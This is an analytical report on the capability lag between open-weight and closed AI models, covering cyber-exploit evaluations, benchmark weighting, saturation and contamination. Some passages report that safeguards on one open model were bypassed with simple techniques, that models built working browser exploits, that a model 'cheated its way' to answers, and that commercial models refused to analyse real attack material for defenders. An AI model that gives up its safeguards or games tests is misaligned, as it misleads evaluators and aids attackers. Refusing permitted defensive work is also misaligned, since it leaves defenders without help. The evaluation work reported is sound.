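Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 but never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. UK AISI and CAISI found that the most capable models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. CAISI used only ExploitBench to score Kimi K3 on its cyber scale, so that score is much less certain than those of other models.

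GLM-5.3 followed within weeks, and in an assessment published on 17 September CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It scored about 9.8 out of 16, or 61%, on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). CAISI took the best of three tries at each flaw, whereas Japan's AI Safety Institute allowed one try and got the 52% shown in the table. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 ran code of its choice on seven of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did so on none in the joint test in July.

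In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, well below GLM-5.2, because it submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute then changed how its testing program passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 52%.

These scores give GLM-5.3 a rough lag of 4.7 months on this one test. It scored 52%, above GPT-5.5's 41% and a little below the 57% of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic opened to outside partners on 7 April. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to hold the weights back for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. The lag is the 143 days between Mythos Preview's opening to partners and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August.

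The calculation combines scores from two laboratories whose results for Opus 4.8 differ by more than 5 points, so GLM-5.3 could be level with Mythos Preview. Even then, the lag would be 4.7 months. Measuring against only publicly available models would give a shorter lag, because it would exclude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's tests led to a similar conclusion. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help, and Abdullahi described the two models as close in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026). Anthropic sells a rival product and had restricted its own model on the grounds that this ability was dangerous, so it had reasons to stress how far the ability had spread, but the American and Japanese results make its finding easier to accept.

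A flaw in V8 alone does not let an attacker take over a whole browser, because browsers have further layers of protection. But Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. In every case, the developers had already published the fix but not yet shipped it to users.

Lee and Barry's lag of six to seven months for the same model is not directly comparable with the 4.7-month figure, because the two counts end on different days. On Epoch AI's cyber scale, GLM-5.3 falls between GPT-5.4, from March, and two April models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Those dates give a lag of six to seven months only if the count runs to October, when Lee and Barry published. The lag is about four to six months if the count ends at the planned release of the weights in late August. The longer figure is right for a defender who asked in October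 how old the freely available abilities were, but it is not evidence that GLM-5.3 arrived with a longer lag than GLM-5.2.

Epoch AI built the Cyber ECI from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. A model that had caught up with the leader in finding flaws but not in exploiting them would still score well below it.

### Finding a flaw and finishing an attack

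Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in real software, with a score of 84.5%. But GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

GLM-5.3 was also weaker on complete attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios, each with several interdependent stages, and it completed three at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The lag on these scenarios was more than eight months if GPT-5.2 was already as good as GLM-5.3, and shorter if only a later model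 was. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

One reason for the difference is that finding a flaw, turning it into an exploit and moving through a network are separate skills, and a developer can train a model in one without the others. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Failure at any stage can stop an attack, so a model that is excellent at finding flaws may still be unable to complete one.

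Remembering code from training may also help models more with finding flaws than with carrying out attacks. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and reviewed the runs in which GLM-5.3 found them. In about 80% of these runs, the model drew on code it remembered from training, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only to support a finding it had already made. A model that has seen the original code can notice what has changed, but it has no memory of a network built for a test. Irregular saw closed models use remembered code too, so memory does not necessarily favour the models that trail them.

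Small differences in reliability also add up over a long attack. Suppose every step succeeds with probability p and the first failure ends the run. For an attack of n steps:

- chance of finishing = pⁿ
- average number of steps completed = p(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

With n = 32, the averages that UK AISI and CAISI measured on The Last Ones correspond to these values:

| Model | Average steps completed | Implied success per step | Implied chance of finishing |
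|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 92.3% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 25% |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 99.3% | 80% |

In the actual runs, Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts and the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven times, so the simple formula somewhat overestimates success. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry. But the table shows how a difference of 7 percentage points in the success rate at each step can separate a model that rarely gets halfway from one that usually finishes.

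Compounding widens the score gap but cannot by itself lengthen the lag. A closed model that first reached 92.3% per step in a given month also first averaged 11 steps that month, so the follower is equally far behind on both measures. The lag can grow with task length only if the models rank differently on short and long tasks, as when GLM-5.2 equalled Opus 4.6 on short tasks but fell behind it on the network. Something other than per-step skill must have made the difference, perhaps the ability to keep to a plan over a long run.

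### The lag that attackers and defenders face

All of these lags compare what models can do without safeguards, but customers get the American models with safeguards on. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. Anthropic's researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards on. For a criminal blocked from using the closed models, the best open-weight model may already be the strongest one available.

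Defenders can run into the same refusals. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a 2026 paper on the effects of holding back open-weight models, describes a case at Hugging Face, which hosts most downloadable models. Commercial models refused to analyse material from a real attack, so Hugging Face staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The paper also distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time a capable attacker needs to find an adequate substitute by any route, and from the time it takes to put an attack or a defence into use. Measuring the lag between release dates does not show how long the other two delays are.

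Price also complicates the comparison. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but at advertised prices a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of one Opus run would therefore cover 71 runs of V4 Pro. If V4 Pro had a 1% chance of finishing a task per run, 71 independent runs would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one success.

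Giving each model the same budget in dollars could therefore shorten the measured lag. The extra runs don't help if every run fails at the same step because the model cannot do it. On a defended network, dozens of failed attempts would probably also raise an alarm, and AISI's simulated networks carry no penalty for alarms.

### Whether the lag is longer on long tasks

AISI's comparison is the best evidence that open-weight models trail further on long tasks. Both open-weight models had a longer lag on the network than on the short tasks, by almost three months for GLM-5.2 and at least two for V4 Pro. GLM-5.3 fits the same pattern, with no lag on finding flaws, a lag of about five months on building exploits, and one of possibly more than eight months on Irregular's scenarios, though these figures come from different testers.

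Kimi K3 does not fit this pattern. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, clearly below GPT-5.5's 41%. On the much longer network attack, Kimi K3 finished once in ten runs and GPT-5.5 twice in ten, according to Digital Today. A model that finishes 20% of the time would finish at most once in ten runs 38% of the time, so these results are too few to show that Kimi K3 was worse than GPT-5.5 on the network. GPT-5.5 was three months old when Kimi K3 was released. By the time of the joint test, the frontier was well ahead of both, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 as the leaders on that network.

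The test setup may also account for some of the difference. The Japanese institute's first run with GLM-5.3 failed because of how the testing program handled the model's earlier reasoning, and that kind of fault does more damage in a task with hundreds of exchanges than in a short one. Evaluators have usually had more practice with the leading closed models, so their setups may be less well tuned for open-weight models, which would tend to make those models look worst on the longest tasks.

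In mid-2026, the cyber lag seems more likely than not to be two or three months longer on multi-step attacks than on short tasks. But the evidence comes from a few simulated networks and a handful of models, which is too little to plan around. Defenders would be safer planning for the four-month lag found on short tasks.

METR's time horizon could test the idea outside cyber, because it measures directly how long a task a model can handle. To convert a ratio of horizons into a lag, one needs the time the frontier takes to double its horizon:

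lag = doubling time × log₂(frontier's horizon / follower's horizon)

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 5 ECI points, or roughly 4.3 months of progress at the frontier. If the frontier could handle eight-hour tasks and an open-weight model could handle two-hour ones, the open-weight model would be two doublings, or about 8.6 months, behind. With a lag of four months, it could handle tasks about half as long as the frontier could. However, METR has published few results for recent open-weight models. A time horizon is also a single number fitted to tasks of many lengths, so checking whether a trailing model does especially badly on long tasks would require comparing success rates at each length.

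Open-weight models can also lag far behind on short tasks. In Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, models reason about 60 photographs from three IKEA builds. This requires no long chain of actions, yet open-weight models trailed by about seven months, about as far as GLM-5.2 trailed in attacking a network. If each photograph counts equally, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, equivalent to roughly one month of lag.

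## How the choice and saturation of benchmarks change the answer

The overall lag depends on which abilities the evaluator tests and how much weight each gets. CAISI combined nine benchmarks to find that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, but V4's performance varied widely across them. The table compares V4 with Claude Opus 4.6, released eleven weeks before it, and GPT-5.5, released the day before it.

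| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
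| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 and GPT-5.5 scored nearly the same on the mathematics contests, and V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test, which is a set of capture-the-flag security puzzles. The cyber score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the puzzles using its IRT model.

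### What dropping a domain would do

Under CAISI's weights, cyber accounts for 7.8 points of the 20-point gap between the average scores of GPT-5.5 and V4, abstract reasoning for 6.6, and mathematics for only 0.4.

The next table gives the averages with some domains left out. CAISI's method would rank the models in the same order as these averages, so the table shows which omissions would put V4 ahead of an older closed model.

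| Domains counted | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 63% | 71% | 83% |
| Without mathematics | 55% | 65% | 79% |
| Without abstract reasoning | 67% | 73% | 84% |
| Without abstract reasoning or cyber | 79% | 82% | 88% |
| Science and mathematics only | 89% | 88% | 93% |

V4 scores higher than Opus 4.6 only when software engineering tests are also excluded, leaving just science and mathematics. Its lag would then be under three months, unless an older closed model had already reached its score. That is close to the two months implied by DeepSeek's own choice of tests.

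Changing the benchmarks' weights can change the gap even if no test is dropped. Counting all nine benchmarks equally would give mathematics a third of the weight instead of a fifth, and the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 would shrink from 20 points to 14. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick the ones that made V4 look weak. But it still made a judgement in giving abstract reasoning, which has a single test, as much weight as software engineering.

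Applying the same counting rule to other scales shows how much the mix of tests can matter. A newer edition of Epoch AI's table includes V4, which the May edition did not, and gives it an ECI score of 149.7. GPT-5 was the first closed model to reach that level, with 150.0, so V4 was 8.5 months behind at release. CAISI's match with GPT-5 gives the same lag, which suggests that differences in their tests explain little of the gap between Epoch AI's four months and CAISI's eight. The agreement is partly luck, because if V4 had scored half a point more, the count would have started at GPT-5 Pro and the lag would have been 6.5 months.

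On version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, V4 was only 2.2 months behind, according to yaroslavvb. That version gives a third of its weight to agentic tasks and includes neither ARC-AGI-2 nor a dedicated cyber test, two of the tests on which V4 did worst in CAISI's evaluation. Revising an index can also change which model leads. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), which used version 4.0, V4 scored 52 and Kimi K2.6 scored 54. On version 4.1, V4 scored higher than every earlier open-weight model, including Kimi K2.6.

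### Why scores converge near the ceiling

A follower can seem to catch up on a benchmark simply because the benchmark is running out of hard questions. To see how, suppose that closed and open-weight models both gain 50 points a month on CAISI's scale, and the open-weight models are always eight months behind. The gap in ability is then always 400 points, or tenfold odds of solving any given task. On a test whose tasks are all equally difficult, the scores would develop like this:

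| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 8 points |
| 8 | 50% | 9% | 41 points |
| 12 | 76% | 24% | 52 points |
| 16 | 91% | 50% | 41 points |
| 24 | 99% | 91% | 8 points |
| 32 | 99.9% | 99% | 1 point |

Between months 12 and 24 the score gap falls from 52 points to 8, although the lag stays the same. The logistic curve that converts ability into a score is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so the same difference in ability produces a smaller difference in score as the models approach 100%.

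In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the SMT contest and V4 scored 96%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about four times V4's. The odds ratio on PortBench is similar, about 4.5, even though the score gap there is 34 points instead of 3. GPT-5.5 solved every problem on OTIS-AIME-2025, so that contest sets no upper limit on its ability.

In principle, measuring the lag in months avoids this problem. In the example, the open-weight model reaches 91% exactly eight months after the closed one. But real scores contain errors, and near the ceiling a small error in the score causes a large error in the measured lag. When the frontier is at about 50%, it gains 2 percentage points in roughly eight days, but going from 97% to 99% takes nearly four months. On PUMaC, which has 55 problems, each problem counts for almost 2 points.

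The resulting error can make the lag look too short or too long. V4 and GPT-5.5 tied on PUMaC, so if the three models in the table were the only ones, V4's lag would be one day. If Opus 4.6 had solved one more problem, it would have matched V4 too, and the lag would be 78 days.

Saturation also makes ties between models less informative. Open and closed models alike largely solve HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, so a tie on it is weak evidence that two models are equally good at programming. RedMonk (2026) points out that Granite 4.1, a model with 30 billion parameters, matches Llama 3.1 405B on HumanEval, and concludes that models with restricted licences do not outperform fully open ones. The tie is even weaker evidence for that conclusion about licences.

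The blogger datamager treats a test as saturated once the best models should score above 90%. By that rule, four of CAISI's nine benchmarks were saturated in April 2026: GPQA Diamond and all three mathematics contests. Together they carry 30% of the weight, so the overall lag depends mostly on the other five.

### Tests that are too hard for older models

Replacing easy tests with hard ones helps compare new models but makes it difficult to rank old ones, whose scores all fall close to zero.

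Suppose two older models are 200 points apart on CAISI's scale, or four months at the pace used above. On 100 questions at their level, they might score 64% and 36%, and the weaker model would almost never score higher. On 100 much harder questions, their expected scores might be 1% and 0.3%, and the weaker model would tie or beat the stronger one nearly half the time.

When yaroslavvb applied version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index to models from every year, a small model called Solar Mini scored above Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 2 70B and Qwen-72B, all stronger open-weight models of its time. Counting Solar Mini would have made it the open-weight leader of early 2024, so yaroslavvb removed it by hand. Less obvious errors could remain among the other early models.

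Some conversions from raw results to index scores also set a floor. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects that gives models an Elo rating. The index subtracts 500 from the rating, divides the result by 2,000, and replaces any negative score with zero, so models rated 200 and 450 both contribute zero.

DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, shows how much early lags can vary. The three figures below all measure the time back to a closed model that matched or slightly beat it.

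| Tests | Matching closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | o1-preview | 3.5 months |
| SemiAnalysis's tests for 2022 to 2024 | GPT-4o | 7.5 months |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 months |

Noise at the bottom of the scale may explain part of the longest lag. Claude 3 Opus is about 6 points below V3 on the ECI, so their equal standing on a different index is surprising. But version 4.1 also gives more weight to agentic work, and V3 may have been weaker at that than at older kinds of test. The 9.8 months are a reasonable estimate of how far V3 trailed on the tasks that mattered in 2026, but a poor one for the tasks people used to compare models in 2024.

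### Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and 16 months

For Llama 3.1 405B, Raschka reports a lag of 71 days and Epoch AI reports 16 months. The two estimates use different scales and different counting rules, since only Epoch AI counts back to GPT-4. The ECI includes all the models involved, so it can separate the effect of the scale from that of the counting rule.

| Scale | Counting from the first closed model at Llama's level | Counting from GPT-4 |
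|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | 71 days | – |
| ECI, October 2025 edition | 71 days | 497 days |
| ECI, mid-2026 edition | 33 days | 497 days |

In Epoch AI's October 2025 edition, Llama scored 128.1 and GPT-4o scored 128.4. GPT-4o was the first closed model to reach Llama's level, as on the Progress Index, so changing the scale makes no difference. The counting rule explains the entire 426-day gap, which is the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

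In the newer edition, Llama scores 0.2 points above GPT-4o instead of 0.4 points below it. The first closed model at Llama's level is then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 33 days before Llama. So the choice of scale changes the lag by up to 38 days, and the choice of counting rule changes it by more than 14 months.

Which model Llama matched also varies by individual benchmark. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* lists a score of 61% on DTBench, a test of conceptual reasoning, against 65% for GPT-4o. On ForecastBench, Llama scored 62.2, ahead of GPT-4o at 60.9 but behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 62.7. A lag of 71 days fits the DTBench result, while 33 days fits the ForecastBench result.

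The counting rule matters so much here because the frontier hardly moved for a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023. GPT-4 led the ECI for about that long, and no later model has led for even a third of that time. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and scored only 2.8 points higher, a gain that would take about ten weeks at the frontier's pace since September 2024.

The 16-month figure is also sensitive to small differences in scores. In the October edition, DeepSeek-V2 missed GPT-4's score by 0.3 points in May 2024. If it had scored slightly higher, open-weight models would have matched GPT-4 in less than 14 months.

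### A separate set of tests for each era

One remedy for both saturation and floor effects is to compare models only on benchmarks from their own era. Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in August 2026, divide the history of language models into three eras. They use four benchmarks for the early era, including GSM8K and HumanEval; harder mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam for the reasoning era; and tests of coding, web research and customer service for the agentic era. On each benchmark, they set the era's best score to 100 and scale the other scores relative to it. A model's overall score is the average of its scaled scores.

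| Era | Closed model to match | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo (75.7) | Llama 3.1 405B (86) | over a year |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | updated DeepSeek R1 (78) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (56.3) | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 (72.4) | 6 months |

In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, 35.8 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo. By the end of that era, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. In the second era, the original R1 started 12.1 points behind, and its May 2025 update closed that gap.

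Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up has halved with each era. The evidence for this is thin, because there are only three eras and the result for the latest one depends on which closed model begins it. They chose Opus 4.5 because most experts date the agentic era from its release, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. The catch-up time fell by 44% counting from Opus 4.5, but by only about 30% counting from GPT-5.2.

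The method also measures how long followers take to match the first leader of an era, and they can take much longer to match later leaders. Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4o was already on sale. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 with a score well below the 72.4 that GLM-5.2 scored when it later passed GPT-5.2.

Scores from different eras are not on a common scale, so the fall in the initial gap from 35.8 points to 12.1 is weak evidence of whether open-weight models had become more competitive. Setting the best score to 100 doesn't correct for saturation. If the best model gets 98% on a test and another gets 95%, the second model's relative score is 97, so the gap is still about 3 points.

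The choice of tests can matter even within an era. R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months on the Progress Index, but on the reasoning tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, only an updated version of R1 matched it, after 8.5 months. They picked their benchmarks partly by personal taste. They report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the latest set, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

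### Keeping one scale for several years

datamager found that the highest score on the Intelligence Index fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, although the models had improved. Artificial Analysis had added harder tests and dropped easier ones. Version 4.0, from January 2026, removed three benchmarks that AI companies had often cited in their marketing, according to VentureBeat. By November, none of the ten tests in that version remained in its original form.

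One way to keep a long series comparable is to run a single version of the index on every model, as yaroslavvb did, and accept that the oldest scores are unreliable. The other is to link old and new tests through models scored on both, as Artificial Analysis does for its Progress Index using item response theory. If few models were scored on both an old test and its replacement, errors in those models' results shift every later score relative to every earlier one.

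Linked scales also differ in whether new data can change old scores. Epoch AI refits everything together, so more than a year after Llama's release, its lag could fall from 71 days to 33. datamager freezes each model's score and adjusts only the estimated difficulty of new tests. This keeps published lags fixed, but it also means that errors in the initial scores are never corrected.

Neither approach works without a supply of hard tests. datamager suggests keeping at least three that are harder than the frontier, letting no single test account for more than 40% of the measurement, and replacing any that are likely to saturate within six months. In August 2026, only two of the Intelligence Index's tests were harder than the frontier. datamager expected two others, SciCode and τ³-Banking, to remain useful beyond 2028, but Artificial Analysis had removed both by October. Anyone relying on a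 particular version of an index should save its component scores, because tests may be removed before they saturate.

### Reporting the spread of lags

Evaluators can also publish the lag on each benchmark instead of combining the scores first. Dborin did this for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, drawing a box plot for each month. Each plot shows the median lag and the range containing the middle half of the lags, so readers can see whether the measures agree.

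The average lag was flat, but the lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests grew moderately. Someone who saw only the shrinking lag on the headline Intelligence Index would have concluded that open-weight models were catching up in general.

A simple average of lags across benchmarks counts a saturated test as much as an informative one and gives extra weight to any ability that several tests cover. Evaluators could reduce both problems by removing saturated tests under a rule chosen in advance and grouping similar tests before averaging. The spread among the remaining lags is different from statistical error. If a follower is one month behind in coding and nine in science, more test questions will not bring those figures together, and a buyer who needs a coding model should use the coding figure.

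## How contamination and test conditions change the answer

A broad set of hard tests can still give the wrong lag if one model was trained on the questions, or gets more time and better software for answering them. The lag for open-weight models is about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones. Leaked questions probably explain only part of that difference.

### How leaked questions shorten a lag

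Suppose a trailing model would score 60% on a benchmark it had never seen, but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions. It gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, for a total of 64%. If the frontier was gaining 2 points a month at that level, the 4 extra points take two months off the measured lag, even though the model is no better at answering users' own questions, which aren't on the test.

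Closed models can memorise questions too, so the effect on the lag depends on the difference:

months taken off the lag = (follower's extra points − older closed model's extra points) / frontier's gain in points per month

Contamination tends to favour the follower even when every developer is equally careless. A backward-looking lag compares a new open-weight model with an older closed one, and public test questions spread across the web in the months between the two releases. A closed model released before the benchmark cannot have been trained on its questions.

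Developers can also train for a known test without using any of its questions. Cloutier and colleagues say developers can easily raise public scores by building many practice tasks that closely mimic the benchmark's. A search of the training data for copied questions would not detect this. Some of the skill will carry over to real work, but the model will probably improve more on the benchmark than on a user's own code. This may be one reason why Cloutier and colleagues prefer working with Claude Fable 5, although Kimi K3 may outscore it on their tests. They also credit Anthropic with better products around the model.

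Contamination may distort the distances between models more than their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores to adjust prices for quality. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models, and the two rankings had an agreement of 0.998. But it moved the estimated yearly change in prices by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original estimate of 0.73. The first-above and last-beaten lags depend only on the ranking, so contamination should distort them less than interpolated lags or score gaps. But two neighbouring models can still swap places with almost no effect on the overall agreement, and one swap can move a lag by months.

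### Private and public benchmarks

The main evidence on private tests comes from the 2026 LessWrong analysis that timed how long open-weight models took to reach set score thresholds. Their lag behind closed models was 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. The analysis infers that developers of open-weight models fail to filter all the benchmark questions out of their training data, train for the tests, or both.

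The public and private benchmarks also differ in what they test. Most of the public ones are exam-style tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, while the private ones include abstract puzzles, unusual machine-learning tasks and METR's long tasks. When the authors grouped the benchmarks by subject, reasoning had the longest lag, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether the subject or the secrecy was responsible.

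Four of the eight private benchmarks are only partly private: FrontierMath, its hardest tier, and both versions of ARC-AGI. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and testers have to send ARC-AGI tasks through the closed developers' own services. Leaks of this kind would raise the closed models' scores, so those models would cross thresholds too early and the measured lag would be too long.

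Testers with private questions also tend to run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosts that promise not to keep data. A fault in a host's setup can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing, which again makes the lag look longer. This mainly affects private benchmarks such as WeirdML, METR's tests and FrontierMath, which are all run through such hosts.

A different weakness of the public scores is that many come from developers who chose their own test settings. About 70% of the scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, come from developers' technical reports. Only six of the 17 benchmarks had a single independent tester who ran every model under comparable conditions. Three of those are public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics contest) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons). Repeating the comparison on those six would remove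 some of the doubt about settings, but the public and private benchmarks would still test different subjects.

The four-month difference is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the effect of leaked questions than as an estimate. The lag could still be longer in everyday use than on private tests, as the authors suspect, because developers train for the kinds of task that benchmarks include, even when the exact questions are secret, and the large closed laboratories get more feedback from paying customers.

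A cleaner experiment would use two sets of questions of the same kind and difficulty and publish only one. Artificial Analysis (2026) made this possible in October by releasing a public subset of its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, adjusted so that models perform about equally well on the public and private questions. If later open-weight models improve more on the public questions than on the private ones, and closed models don't, contamination will be the most likely reason.

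### DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's

A second comparison covers a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI placed it eight months behind the frontier on CAISI's own tests, but level with the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the tests DeepSeek chose. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated a lag of roughly 3 to 6 months, which falls between CAISI's two results.

DeepSeek also reported that in its internal tests of agent work, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5, closed models released seven and five months earlier. These private tests showed a longer lag than DeepSeek's public benchmarks suggested, which makes it harder to dismiss CAISI's figure as biased against DeepSeek.

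Developers have a reason to feature the tests on which their models do well. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Winning 19 of 35 would put Kimi K3 slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it ranked below GPT-5.6 Sol on the independent Intelligence Index.

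The choice of tests is a separate issue from whether the tests are secret. CAISI's suite includes one public and one private software engineering test, so public and private results can be compared within a single subject. The table combines CAISI's results for V4 Pro with those from its later assessment of GLM-5.2.

| Model | Access | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
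| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 74% | 44% |

V4 Pro and Opus 4.8 both do worse relative to GPT-5.5 on the private test than on the public one. V4 Pro goes from 7 points behind to 34 behind, and Opus 4.8 goes from 6 points ahead to 17 behind. V4 Pro's result looks like contamination, but the shift for Opus 4.8 means that either GPT-5.5 is unusually good at rewriting programs in another language, or Anthropic's models also benefit from familiarity with SWE-Bench Verified. From the public test to the private one, scores fall by 19 and 26 points for the two Claude models and by 30 or more for the two open-weight models, so less than half of the open-weight models' drop is specific to them.

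There are two good reasons to question CAISI's eight-month figure. First, outsiders can't rerun PortBench, and CAISI had not yet published a full description of it when it announced the result. Second, CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, and its headline comparison is between American and Chinese models. In the same week, Artificial Analysis, a private firm, scored V4 Pro at 52 and GPT-5.5 at 60. An 8-point gap does not by itself imply any particular lag, though it sounds much smaller than eight months.

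CAISI took several steps that partly address this. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It ran V4 Pro's weights on cloud servers it controlled, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and gave every model the same agent software and token budgets. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA Diamond score to rule out a faulty setup. And it published findings that favoured DeepSeek: on five of seven benchmarks, V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI chose for the price comparison.

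These precautions have limits. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, so an evaluator can match DeepSeek's score on it and still miss a fault that appears only after a hundred steps of agent work. Committing to a suite in advance stops an evaluator from dropping awkward results, but the evaluator may already know which subjects Chinese models do badly on. The best reason to trust the eight-month estimate is that Epoch AI's scale, which relies on public results, also puts V4 Pro level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own comparison, which matches V4 Pro with models two months old, is a reasonable guide only to work that resembles the tests DeepSeek chose.

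### The Artificial Analysis results of October 2026

On 6 November, VnExpress's *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026), drawing on Business Insider, reported that Chinese open-weight models might be weaker than earlier estimates suggested. The results came from version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, published on 27 October. In version 4.2, released in September, the firm had already given more weight to withheld questions so that developers could not game the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

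Version 5 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge. Tests with private questions or withheld answers carry 60% of the weight.

| Test | Task | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from long business projects | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 office workflows across several apps | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 100 tasks based on long documents | 5% | No |
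| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to real open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks in a command-line environment | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 scientific research tasks | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 expert-level questions | 10% | No |

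Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out, scored 46, which put it 12 points behind, compared with a gap of 3 on the previous version. The best models that people could already download, GLM-5.3 and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. The 26-point gap between Opus 5.5 and the best downloadable models lasted only until 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

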